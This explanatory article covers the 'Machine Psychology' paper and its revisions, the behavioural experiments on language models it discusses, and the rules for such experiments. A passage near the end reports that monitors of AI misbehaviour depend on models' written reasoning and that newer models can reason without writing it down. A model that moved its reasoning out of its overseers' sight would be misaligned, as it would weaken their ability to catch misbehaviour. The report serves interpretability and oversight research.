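# The "Machine Psychology" paper by Hagendorff and colleagues: its proposal, revisions and critics

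## The paper and its revisions from 2023 to 2024

Machine psychology is the study of large language models through behavioural experiments modelled on those of psychology. A large language model (hereafter "model") is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Thilo Hagendorff, who leads an AI safety research group at the University of Stuttgart, proposed the field under that name in *Machine Psychology* (2023), which he wrote alone. In August 2024 he and seven co-authors replaced the paper with a new text.

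The bat-and-ball puzzle is an example of such an experiment. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people answer ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents. Psychologists like the puzzle because the usual mistake gives evidence of how people reached it. They subtract the dollar from the total and stop there, which suggests that they relied on a quick intuition and didn't check it.

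A researcher can type the same puzzle into a model. The typed text, called the prompt, serves as the stimulus would in an experiment on people. If the model answers ten cents, something in its processing may resemble the human shortcut, or its training text may contain many people giving that answer. The correct answer, five cents, is no easier to interpret, since the puzzle is famous and the model may be recalling a printed solution. Researchers call this problem contamination, meaning that the model's training data contains test material. So the researcher changes the objects and prices, asks again many times, and looks at how the answers shift.

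Machine psychology differs from two more established ways of studying models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models, and an answer of "ten cents" would count there as one wrong answer among thousands. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model from its internal activity. Machine psychologists study the model from the outside, as psychologists usually study people, and infer what they can from prompts and replies.

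### Where the proposal came from

In 2019, before ChatGPT was released, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed in *Machine behaviour* that machines be studied the way behavioural scientists study living things. They complained that the people studying how AI systems behave were mostly the engineers who had built them. They wanted a separate science, and they took much of its plan from the study of animals. The biologist Niko Tinbergen had held that a full account of any animal behaviour answers four questions: what mechanism produces it, how it develops over the animal's life, what function it serves, and how it evolved. Rahwan and his colleagues asked the same questions about machines. For a program that recommends videos, the mechanism would be the algorithm and the data it receives. Development would cover its training and later adjustment, function would be what it does for the company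 and the viewers, and evolution would be the way engineers copy code and designs from one system into the next.

Their proposal covered single machines, groups of machines, and mixed groups of machines and people. Köbis and Rahwan (2021), in *The science of machine behaviour*, described machine behaviour as an emerging approach that applies concepts and methods from across the behavioural sciences to intelligent machines. Much of their interest was in how machines affect people, for instance whether an AI agent can corrupt human morals by setting a bad example. The 2019 article also warned that machines may behave quite unlike any animal or person, so methods that work on living subjects may not work on them.

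Hagendorff's proposal is much narrower, applying one discipline, psychology, to one kind of machine, the language model. This focus is practical because a language model, unlike a trading algorithm, can take instructions in ordinary language. Many psychology experiments consist of little more than a short story and a question, so researchers can give them to a model almost unchanged.

In 2022 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, a set of tasks from cognitive psychology. It matched or beat people on many of the short written problems but failed badly on causal reasoning, and small changes in wording could make its answers completely wrong. Marilù Miotto and colleagues gave the same model questionnaires about personality and values. This research had no common name or rules. Some researchers called it artificial cognition, others AI psychometrics, and each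 group decided for itself how to word prompts and how often to repeat them.

Hagendorff wanted to bring these experiments under one heading and give them shared standards. His research project at the University of Stuttgart, *Investigating Emergent Abilities and Their Normative Implications in Language Models*, has much the same agenda. Its stated goals include methodological rules for the field, especially for prompt design, and a set of exemplary studies. The project also covers the pitfalls of describing a model's behaviour in rich psychological terms. It focuses particularly on morally significant behaviour, such as deception, bias and moral decision-making, which helps explain why an AI safety researcher would turn to psychology.

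### Six versions under one record

Hagendorff posted the paper on arXiv, a public server where researchers share papers before (or without) journal publication. The server keeps every version of a paper under a single record. He posted the first version on 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He revised it on 11 April, 5 July and 23 October 2023, and posted a fifth version in July 2024. He was the sole author of all five. In the long title of the 2023 paper, Hagendorff described it as an investigation of "emergent capabilities and behavior" in models "using psychological methods".

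The sixth version, of 8 August 2024, has eight authors, a two-word title and a new text. In University of Stuttgart's *New Publication* (2024), Hagendorff's institute wrote the same day that the idea had gained momentum, which led to a decision to expand the project and assemble a team to rewrite the paper as a comprehensive perspective, an article that argues for a direction of research and reviews the work done so far. The account mentions no fault in the earlier text, but the team also changed several of the paper's positions.

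The new authors came from Google DeepMind, the Helmholtz Institute for Human-Centered AI and TU Munich. Ishita Dasgupta of Google DeepMind shares first authorship with Hagendorff. The others are Binz, Stephanie Chan, Andrew Lampinen, Jane Wang, Zeynep Akata and Schulz. Several had already run the kind of experiment that Hagendorff had set out to organise. Binz and Schulz had tested GPT-3, and Dasgupta, Lampinen and Chan had worked on a 2022 study of whether models, like people, judge an argument's logic by how believable its conclusion is.

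The paper's authorship is easy to get wrong. The record shared by the 2023 and 2024 versions lists the eight current authors beside the original submission date. A citation drawn from it therefore reads "Hagendorff et al., 2023", which suggests that a large team with Google DeepMind members launched the field in March 2023, when no such team existed. *Attention heads of large language models*, a 2025 survey of interpretability research, makes the reverse mistake. It credits Hagendorff alone with a programme covering the four research areas of the eight-author text (heuristics and biases, social interactions, language, and learning). Confusing the versions matters to anyone who quotes the paper, because the two texts conflict on some points.

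### What the rewrite changed

The 2023 paper is organised around a table of ten subfields of psychology, including social, moral, developmental and clinical psychology, judgement and decision-making, creativity, personality and learning. For each, Hagendorff suggested how its questions might be adapted to study models. A psychologist in almost any subfield could find a relevant row and start testing, but the table is less useful for deciding which experiments are worth running. Clinical psychology, for example, deals with suffering and disorder in people, and it is far from obvious what a model's answers to a clinical questionnaire would be evidence of.

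In 2024 the team replaced the table with the four areas, which do not include personality. The team had also grown more wary of self-report measures, which ask subjects to describe themselves, and they revised the rules for prompts.

The revisions also made a deeper change, to the purpose of an experiment. In 2023, Hagendorff called his stance behaviourist. Behaviourists, who dominated psychology in the United States for much of the first half of the twentieth century, wanted to describe how stimuli lead to responses without appealing to anything unobserved in between. This stance is attractive for studying machines because a researcher can record a model's inputs and outputs without deciding whether it has beliefs or a personality.

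It fitted poorly with the rest of the paper, though. Creativity, personality and moral judgement are inner properties of the kind a strict behaviourist would leave out. Psychologists call such a property a construct, meaning something unobserved, such as a trait or an ability, that a test is meant to measure. A researcher who uses a test to report on a model's creativity is going beyond a description of stimulus and response.

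Hagendorff and his co-authors addressed this in 2024 by asking for experiments that test hypotheses about constructs. With the bat-and-ball puzzle, for example, a researcher taking a behaviourist approach could simply report that a model answers ten cents in 70 of 100 trials. In a hypothesis-driven experiment, she would first propose a cause for the error, such as the model giving whichever number the wording most readily suggests. If she is right, the errors should become rare when she rewrites the puzzle so that the wording no longer suggests a wrong number, even if the arithmetic stays just as hard. If they stay as common as before, the hypothesis is wrong. This design takes more work, but because the results can disprove the hypothesis, they reveal more about how a model arrives at its answers.

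The team also dropped Hagendorff's 2023 claim that a model's success on a task is a sign that the matching human ability is grounded in language. The reasoning is that a model of the GPT-3 type learns only from text, so whatever it can do must come from text. If it passes a test of some human ability, then language must be enough to produce that ability, and perhaps people get it from language too.

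The last step does not follow. The false-belief task, for example, is a standard test of whether a child understands that other people can be mistaken. A girl puts her chocolate in a drawer and leaves, someone moves it to a cupboard, and the child has to say where the girl will look when she comes back. If a model reliably answers "the drawer" across new versions of the story, this shows at most that the right answer can be reached through text. Children may reach it differently, because they also watch faces, follow other people's gaze, and have their own experience of being wrong about where things are.

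A further difficulty is that people who already understood false beliefs wrote the stories and conversations the model learned from, which therefore contain traces of that ability. Studying a model that picks up those traces reveals little about how the writers acquired the ability. GPT-3 also learned from about 300 billion words and word fragments, while a four-year-old has heard tens of millions of words at most.

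The evidence on whether human abilities depend on language comes from studies of people, and a model's score cannot settle the question. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported in 2000 that a man who had lost most of his grammar to brain damage could still pass false-belief tests. But Candida Peterson and Siegal had found in 1995 that deaf children from hearing families often failed these tests well after the age at which hearing children pass them, which suggests that conversation helps children develop the ability.

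It can support a more modest conclusion, about what a learner doesn't need. Schulz drew such a conclusion in a May 2024 Helmholtz Munich interview, *Teaching AI Psychological Skills for Better Diagnosis and Therapies*. His group had shown GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, pictures of block towers and asked whether each would stand or fall. He said its predictions were almost as accurate as those of human participants, and he took this as a challenge to the belief that a learner needs physical interaction to understand such things. If the result holds, it is evidence that not every possible learner needs physical interaction, but it doesn't show how people learn that towers fall.

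### Publication and uptake

For most of its history the paper was available only as a preprint, and researchers cited it as one. It has since appeared in the 2026 volume of *Science Advances* as "Machine psychology for language models", according to the publication list in Helmholtz Munich's *Dr. Eric Schulz*. The list gives the same eight authors in the same order as the 2024 preprint. The single-author text of 2023 is still only a preprint.

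The name caught on well before that. *Narrative coherence in neural language models* (2025) credits Hagendorff with naming the proposal to apply the methods of psychology and cognitive science to models, and places its own work in that line. *Examining Chat GPT with nonwords and machine psycholinguistic techniques*, also from 2025, treats machine psychology as an emerging discipline and extends it to psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. The researchers gave ChatGPT invented words and compared its responses with people's to find where each does better or worse. They assumed that the underlying processes differ, which is a more cautious starting point than Hagendorff's in 2023.

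In a methods chapter, *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, Palminteri argues that psychologists developed their behavioural methods to study minds whose neural workings they could not access, which makes these methods a practical choice for studying models. Palminteri also borrows from biology the notion of an umwelt, the world as a particular animal perceives it, and asks what a model's umwelt is and which tasks make sense within it. This returns the field to the study of animals, where Rahwan and his colleagues had started.

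The most visible sign of the field's acceptance is Schulz's job title. Helmholtz Munich, where he directs the Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists him as Professor of Machine Psychology at TU Munich. The title is limited evidence of outside approval, since Schulz is one of the paper's eight authors and was experimenting on GPT-3 before the field had its name. In the 2024 interview, he told Helmholtz Munich that his biggest challenge was convincing people that machine psychology is a serious field, and that many remained sceptical about applying psychological methods to AI at all.

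The term has also spread beyond its first meaning, and a search for it will turn up two other kinds of work as well. The flagship project on Schulz's profile is Centaur, a model trained on ten million decisions that more than 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. It is meant to predict and explain human behaviour, so it uses a machine to study people. Robert Johansson uses "machine psychology" in another sense, as the survey of attention heads notes. He builds AI systems that learn by operant conditioning, the shaping of behaviour through its consequences.

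## Why study behaviour, and the four research areas

### The case against relying on benchmarks

Machine learning researchers usually divide a collection of examples in two, train a system on one part and test it on the other. If a program trained on one set of cat and dog photographs can label a second set correctly, it has learned something more general than the first set of pictures.

In the 2024 paper, Hagendorff and his co-authors argue that this method suits language models badly. Developers train models on so much of the internet that they can't easily keep test items out of the training data. They also train a model to predict the next piece of text and then find that it can do other things, such as picking up a new task from a few examples. Testing how well the model predicts more text would be a poor measure of those abilities. This second argument is somewhat weaker now than in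 2024, because developers also train models directly on tasks such as mathematics and programming. It still holds for much of what psychologists want to study, since developers don't deliberately train models to get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong.

Benchmark designers have responded with collections meant only for testing, such as BIG-bench, which has more than 200 tests. Many of these still produce a score, which is mainly useful for ranking models. Two models can reach the same score in very different ways. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. They also cite research on walking robots, in which a very simple controller that ignored its sensors did about as well on the usual benchmarks as controllers trained by trial and error. When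 the researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers got much worse while the simple one kept working, a difference the benchmark scores had not shown.

Hagendorff and his co-authors give four reasons for studying behaviour directly. First, users encounter a model's behaviour, so that is what people ultimately care about. Second, behaviour is often too complex to predict from what researchers currently understand of a model's internal activity. Third, many interesting behaviours appear only in models with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Prompts work as well on these models as on small ones, whereas interpretability researchers often have to simplify the model or the data. Fourth, academics can experiment on commercial models whose inner workings the developers keep secret. The last two reasons are about convenience and access and don't show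 that behavioural experiments explain more. The second reason matters most, and it depends on how far interpretability research has come.

### From an answer to a construct

The team recommends experiments in which a model should show behaviour Y if it has construct X and behaviour Z if it lacks X. In the story of the girl and her chocolate, X is the ability to keep track of other people's beliefs. A model with that ability should answer "the drawer", where she left the chocolate, and a model without it should answer "the cupboard", where the chocolate is now.

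Inferring X from Y is risky because Y may have another cause. A model might say "the drawer" because stories of this type nearly always end that way. The researcher needs a control, a version of the task in which the two explanations predict different answers. For example, the girl could watch through a window while someone moves the chocolate. A model that tracks beliefs should then switch to "the cupboard", while one that follows the usual pattern should still say "the drawer".

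A model's failure to show a behaviour is also unreliable evidence that it lacks the underlying ability. People who can add still make mistakes in easy sums, and people sometimes speak their own language in broken sentences. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, what a person can do, and performance, what the person does on a given occasion. Likewise, a model may have an ability that it doesn't show when a prompt is confusing. Cherep and colleagues draw the same lesson from research on animals, where scientists have often blamed failure on a lack of intelligence when the test was badly designed.

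This distinction is easy to abuse. If someone counts every success as evidence of an ability and blames every failure on performance, no result can refute the claim. The explanation for a failure has to be testable too. If a researcher thinks confusing wording caused the failure, she should be able to fix the wording and see the model succeed.

### Heuristics and biases

Heuristics are mental shortcuts, and biases are the regular errors they cause. The bat-and-ball puzzle comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people question a tempting answer. The bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. If the ball costs x dollars, then 2x + 1.00 = 1.10, so the ball costs five cents. People who answer ten cents subtract 1.00 from 1.10 but forget to halve the result.

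The test has two other types of question. In one, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the test-taker must work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the correct answer is 5. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the test-taker must work out when it covered half the lake. The correct answer is day 47, not day 24.

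For *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote 50 new versions of each type so that models could not just recall the famous answers. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. They compared 455 people with ten OpenAI models, counting how often each gave the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

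| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models mostly failed in other ways (GPT-1 answered one question with "a lot"). So the human-like error appeared as models became able to understand the questions and then largely disappeared with ChatGPT.

One possible reason is that the ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working. To test this, the researchers told them to give only the shortest possible answer. ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% to 88%, and ChatGPT-3.5's did not change significantly, so written working can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also told the older GPT-3 model to use algebra. Its correct answers rose from 5% to 28%, but wrong answers other than the tempting one rose from 15% to 43%. This suggests that GPT-3 struggled partly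 with the algebra, and not only with resisting the tempting answer.

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) tried a different control in an earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*. When they removed the phrase "more than", the GPT-3 model answered every bat-and-ball question correctly. But if the food processor simply costs $40, subtraction, the shortcut that failed before, gives the right answer. The result therefore shows that the model could subtract, but not whether it could have solved the harder problem.

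The study's best control is in its second set of questions, each of which contains a hidden mistake. A well-known example asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah's Ark. A model may miss the mistake only because it lacks the relevant knowledge. So after each answer that missed the mistake, the researchers asked the model separately about the relevant fact, and counted the original answer as a shortcut only if the model got that fact right. The GPT-3 model still missed the mistake in 72% of these questions, while ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly.

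Newer models often do better than people on decision tasks, but they don't decide in the same way. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models a game in which a coin lies in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player names a colour and places a bet. The models nearly always named the more common colour, which people often failed to do when the split was close to even. People bet about a quarter of their points on a 6-to-4 split and much more when the odds improved. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1 bet about 90% of theirs whatever the odds, and they earned the highest scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro bet very little and did worse than people. Heavy betting makes sense for a player who cares only about average winnings, because any bet with better than even odds gains points on average. Caution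 lowers a player's score in this game, but it is reasonable for someone who needs the money for rent.

### Social interactions

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe and want. In early 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 passed false-belief tests about as well as nine-year-old children. In one of his stories, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but can't see inside. When Kosinski had the model complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%.

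Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the stories so that the right answer changed too. When he made the bag transparent, the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. It gave "chocolate" 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model gave the basket 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

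Ullman argues that a few such failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it would be a mistake to give it 99%, because the failure suggests it never learned to multiply.

The failures also need controls. Ullman first reported that the model failed a second question in the transparent bag story, about which food Sam is delighted to have found. He traced that failure to an accidental double space in his prompt, and without it the model favoured popcorn, the right answer. In the cat story, he added a sentence saying that John and Mark don't know what happened while they were away, which might mislead a careful human reader about Mark.

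Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the cause of the transparent-bag failures by changing the story in small steps, each testing a different explanation. They found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. A model with this gap in common sense might still handle beliefs correctly when told plainly what Sam has noticed. The paper's method lets researchers test the appeal to performance experimentally.

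Later models pass more of these tests. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes research in which GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and beat them at understanding irony. It also notes that the test stories may have been in GPT-4's training data, and that models sometimes fail reworded versions.

Some researchers have therefore replaced stories with games, in which the model has to act on predictions about another player. In a study released as a preprint in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, Elif Akata and colleagues had models play simple games over many rounds. GPT-4 did well in games that rewarded self-interest, but after a single betrayal it never cooperated again. It was also poor at taking turns with a partner who preferred a different outcome, but improved when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing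 its own.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried the same prompt on newer models. In one of their games, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The models and 67 people played the employee for 150 rounds, against a program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points a round, which did not differ significantly from the human result. GPT-4.1 earned 18.5 with an ordinary prompt and 27.8 when told to predict the employer's choice first.

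It is doubtful that better predictions caused the improvement. Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved, from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were worse than chance, and DeepSeek's model improved with predictions no better than chance. Groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped some models mainly by making their play less repetitive. The evidence for GPT-5 is stronger. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, it adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned and did better than people.

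### The psychology of language

Psycholinguists often study how people process a sentence by measuring where readers slow down. Language models offer a similar measure, because a model gives every possible next word a probability, p. Researchers convert this into surprisal, −log₂ p, measured in bits. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. People tend to read high-surprisal words more slowly.

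Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, used surprisal to find out whether models had learned a rule about words that are not there. In "I know what the fox caught last night", nothing follows "caught", although the verb needs an object. Linguists call the empty place a gap and the word "what" its filler. A filler needs a gap, and a gap needs a filler, so only two of these four sentences are grammatical:

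| | No filler ("that") | Filler ("what") |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | (a) I know that the fox caught a hen last night. | (b) I know what the fox caught a hen last night. |
| Gap | (c) I know that the fox caught last night. | (d) I know what the fox caught last night. |

A model that has learned the rule should assign higher surprisal to the end of (b) than to the end of (a), and lower surprisal to the end of (d) than to the end of (c). Wilcox and his colleagues combined the two comparisons into one number, [S(b) − S(a)] − [S(d) − S(c)], where S is the surprisal of the words at the end. The number should be clearly above zero if the model has linked fillers to gaps, and about zero if it hasn't. Each subtraction compares the same words in two contexts, so rare words and long sentences can't produce the effect by themselves.

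*Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, 2021) applied the test to GPT-2, GPT-3 and two older neural networks, using 63 sentences with gaps in different positions. All four had learned the link. A simple statistical model limited to five words at a time had not, which suggests that counting common phrases isn't enough to learn it. In one case the filler lowered surprisal after the gap by about 4 bits, making the words there about 16 times as likely.

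They then tested "islands", the parts of a sentence where English doesn't allow such a gap. ("I know what the farmer saw the fox that caught" is not English.) *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) explains the prediction that a filler should make no difference to how surprising a gap is inside an island. The models had learned most of the islands in the 2021 tests. Many linguists had thought these restrictions too subtle to learn without some inborn knowledge of grammar. One of the older networks did about as well as GPT-3 after training on only 90 million words of Wikipedia, which the researchers estimated is about as many words as a child hears by the age of eight. This is good evidence that a learner can pick up the pattern from text alone, though children may learn it in another way.

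The method is harder to use on the newest commercial models, because their developers seldom let researchers see the probability of each word in a prompt, a measure psycholinguists have found especially useful. Outsiders can therefore study only part of a closed model's behaviour. The 2025 study that gave ChatGPT invented words compared its replies with people's instead of using word probabilities.

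### Learning

Language models learn in two ways. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. After training, the model can also learn from examples in a prompt while its weights stay the same, which researchers call in-context learning. This ability surprised many researchers because nobody had designed it.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked what in the training data produces in-context learning. They suspected that the cause was the uneven way words occur. A rare name may be absent from a thousand pages and then appear ten times on one, a pattern they call burstiness. To control this exactly, they trained small networks on pictures of 1,623 handwritten characters instead of text. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels, followed by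 one more character for the network to label. In the bursty sequences, that last character had already appeared three times, so the network could label it either by using the earlier examples or by memorising the labels during training.

Two tests separated these strategies. In one, the researchers used characters the network had never seen and labelled them at random, so that only looking back at the earlier examples could help. In the other, they used familiar characters but left them out of the earlier examples, so that only memory could help. More bursty training data made networks better at the first test and worse at the second. Raising the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. Networks did well on both tests only when some characters were much more common than others, roughly as words are in natural languages, where the second most common word occurs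 about half as often as the most common and the third about a third as often. Transformers, the design behind current language models, learned from the examples in front of them, but older recurrent networks of the same size did not.

The researchers changed the training data themselves, so this is stronger evidence of cause than prompting a finished model could provide. Its weakness is that it comes from small networks that label pictures, and the result may not carry over to large language models. The explanation is plausible for language models because text has the same uneven patterns, but the experiment did not test them.

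Li and colleagues studied how newer models use this kind of learning. In their version of the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws cards from four decks. Two decks pay large rewards but produce a net loss over time, and two pay smaller rewards but produce a net gain. The player can discover this only by drawing. All five models did significantly better than people, and most also learned faster. When the researchers fitted a mathematical model of learning to the choices, they found that the language models relied more on accumulated past results than people did and more consistently chose the deck that seemed best. By the end, people drew about equally from the two good decks, which were worth the same on average, while each language model favoured one of them, though not always the same one.

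### Behaviour and the inside of the model

Critics can argue that no amount of behavioural research will reveal how a model works. The philosopher Ned Block made a version of this argument in 1981. He imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. Its behaviour would match an intelligent person's, but few people would call it intelligent once they knew how it worked. Ullman draws on Block to argue that a model could one day pass every false-belief test without having theory of mind. He adds that the tests could still be valid for children, because researchers have other reasons to think children work differently.

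Nobody could build Block's table, and new test questions rule out simple lookup. But a model could still answer the new questions using a large collection of shallow patterns that happens to cover them. Ullman worries that publishing more variations will make this problem worse, since developers may train later models on them.

Hagendorff and his co-authors reply that psychological terms can explain a person's behaviour without matching any particular set of brain cells. They borrow the anthropologists' phrase "thick description" for such explanations, and argue that researchers need them for models when an account of the network's activity is not enough. This is reasonable as long as the terms help to predict something new. Saying that a model "relies on intuition", for example, adds little unless it helps to predict which questions the model will get wrong.

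Interpretability researchers have recently given some support to the claim that behaviour is too complex to predict from a model's internals. In December 2025 Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to more immediate problems. A year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully.

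But Lindsey also gives a reason to look inside models more often. Researchers who monitor models for bad behaviour rely heavily on the reasoning that models write out, and newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The change also affects some behavioural research. In 2023 Hagendorff and colleagues could see written working in 97% of ChatGPT-3.5's answers to the reflection test, and used it to help explain the model's success. Experiments that compare answers across carefully varied prompts are less affected, because they don't depend on the model showing its working.

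Cherep and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, and the example of the transparent popcorn bag shows how they could be combined. A researcher could vary the story until she knew which detail caused the wrong answer, then search the model's internal activity for signs that it represents what Sam can see. If she found any, she could strengthen or suppress that activity and ask the model again what Sam believes.

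## The rules for experiments and how they have held up

Small changes to a prompt can change a model's answer, so a researcher who tries enough wordings can often get the result she wants. In the 2023 paper, Hagendorff warned that this makes machine psychology prone to p-hacking, or adjusting a study until it gives a publishable result. If each of 20 independent wordings has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 64%. Running all 20 may take only minutes.

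Hagendorff set out six rules for experiments in a table: avoid contamination, use many versions of each prompt, control for technical biases, use prompts that improve reasoning, choose suitable settings, and evaluate the outputs carefully.

### The six rules applied to one puzzle

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model makes the usual human mistake on the bat-and-ball puzzle. She writes a new version, in which a pan and its lid cost $2.60 together and the pan costs $2.00 more than the lid. The lid costs $0.30 and the pan $2.30, but someone who only subtracts $2.00 from $2.60 will answer that the lid costs $0.60.

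The new objects and prices are meant to guard against contamination. Many early studies copied their prompts from psychology papers. Hagendorff advised researchers to keep the structure of a task but change its wording, characters and order. If the model says the lid costs $0.05, it has probably repeated the answer to the original puzzle. A correct answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned from printed solutions to subtract and then halve. To check, the researcher can say that the pan costs $2.00 rather than $2.00 more than the lid. The lid then costs $0.60, and a model that still answers $0.30 is applying the original puzzle's solution to a different problem.

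One puzzle isn't enough to test a model, since the answer may depend on a quirk of its wording. If a model makes the intuitive error on 4 of 5 versions, its true error rate could plausibly be from 38% to 96%. With 40 errors in 50 versions, the range narrows to 67% to 89%. These ranges account only for the kinds of variation the researcher included, so fifty puzzles that differ only in objects and prices show little about how the model handles sentences with a different structure. Hagendorff suggested producing the versions automatically or asking assistants who don't know the hypothesis to write them.

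Small samples are still common. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers ranked eight model variants by consistency and then checked how well their own data supported the ranking. They warn that readers tend to remember the order of the models, which is the result that a few dozen prompts support least.

The technical biases in the table come from research on GPT-3. The model was biased towards information near the end of a prompt (recency bias), answers that appeared often in the prompt's examples (majority label bias), and words that were common in its training data (common token bias). If a researcher always offers the options $0.30, $0.05 and $0.60 in that order, a bias towards the last option would look like the intuitive error. She can avoid this by using all six possible orders equally often, so that each answer appears equally often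 in each position. If she includes solved examples, she should also vary which letter is correct. A drawback of offering options is that the model can check whether $0.30 works without having to come up with it.

Hagendorff also recommended prompts that improve reasoning, because testing a model with only a bare question may underestimate its ability. The best known is chain-of-thought prompting, which can be as simple as adding "Let's think step by step". Researchers can also include solved examples, split a problem into parts, or collect several reasoned answers and take the most common. This advice suits the pan-and-lid experiment poorly, because the researcher is studying a shortcut that an instruction to work step by step may remove. She would do better to run the puzzle with and without the instruction. Hagendorff did note that the effects of such prompts could themselves be studied.

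Hagendorff preferred to use the largest available model and to set its temperature to 0 when a study must be exactly reproducible. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is.

Under his last rule, researchers may grade short, regular answers automatically, but people should grade long ones. A model might write that the lid costs $0.30 and the pan $2.30, which makes $2.60. A program that searches for ".60" would wrongly count this as the intuitive error. If the researcher asks for the final answer after a fixed marker, such as four hash signs, the program can ignore the steps before it.

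Grading errors can be larger than the effects under study. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) tested the model Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level mathematics problems under 16 combinations of settings and prompts. Their grading program put accuracy at 22–24%, but when they checked all 624 answers by hand, it rose to 29–32%. Much of the gap came from correct answers in a form the program didn't recognise.

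### What changed in 2024

In the 2024 paper, the team recommended comparing models of different sizes instead of preferring the largest. This is an improvement for anyone studying how a behaviour develops. A researcher who had tested only the newest model in the bat-and-ball study would have missed the human-like errors. The team also gave a larger role to grading by other models, which makes it practical to study thousands of long answers.

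The 2024 recommendations leave out two pieces of Hagendorff's 2023 advice, although the paper still cites research on reproducibility in psychology and AI. He had suggested pre-registration, in which researchers publish their plan before running the study so that they can't quietly change the prompts afterwards. He doubted that many would bother for an experiment that takes a few minutes, and proposed shared code and data as a minimum requirement. Leaving these out matters because none of the six rules would stop the pan-and-lid researcher from trying 20 sets of prompts and reporting one.

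Others have since filled part of the gap. In 2026, Feuerriegel, Barrie and many co-authors, including Schulz and Rahwan, published *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, an agreed list of what such studies should disclose. *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) proposes "prompt cards" for documenting prompts. But even a fully documented study can become impossible to repeat. *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025) points out that companies withdraw old models, and that a chatbot with memory switched on may adapt to the researcher using it.

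### The predicted replication crisis

In the fifth version of the paper, posted in July 2024, Hagendorff predicted that the field would face a replication crisis. Psychology had gone through one in the 2010s, when new experiments failed to reproduce many published findings.

By then he and two colleagues at Stuttgart had already tried to reproduce the reported effects of five prompting techniques, in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024). They picked 150 tasks by hand from each of five collections of reasoning problems, including the reflection test, 750 in all. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 at temperature 0 between 6 and 17 June 2024.

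| Addition to the prompt | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 0% |
| A description of the model as an expert | +1% |
| An emotional appeal, such as "This is very important to my career" | +1% |
| A biography of a highly educated user | −1% |
| A biography of a poorly educated user | −1% |
| The question repeated | Significant gain for the two Llama 3 models only |

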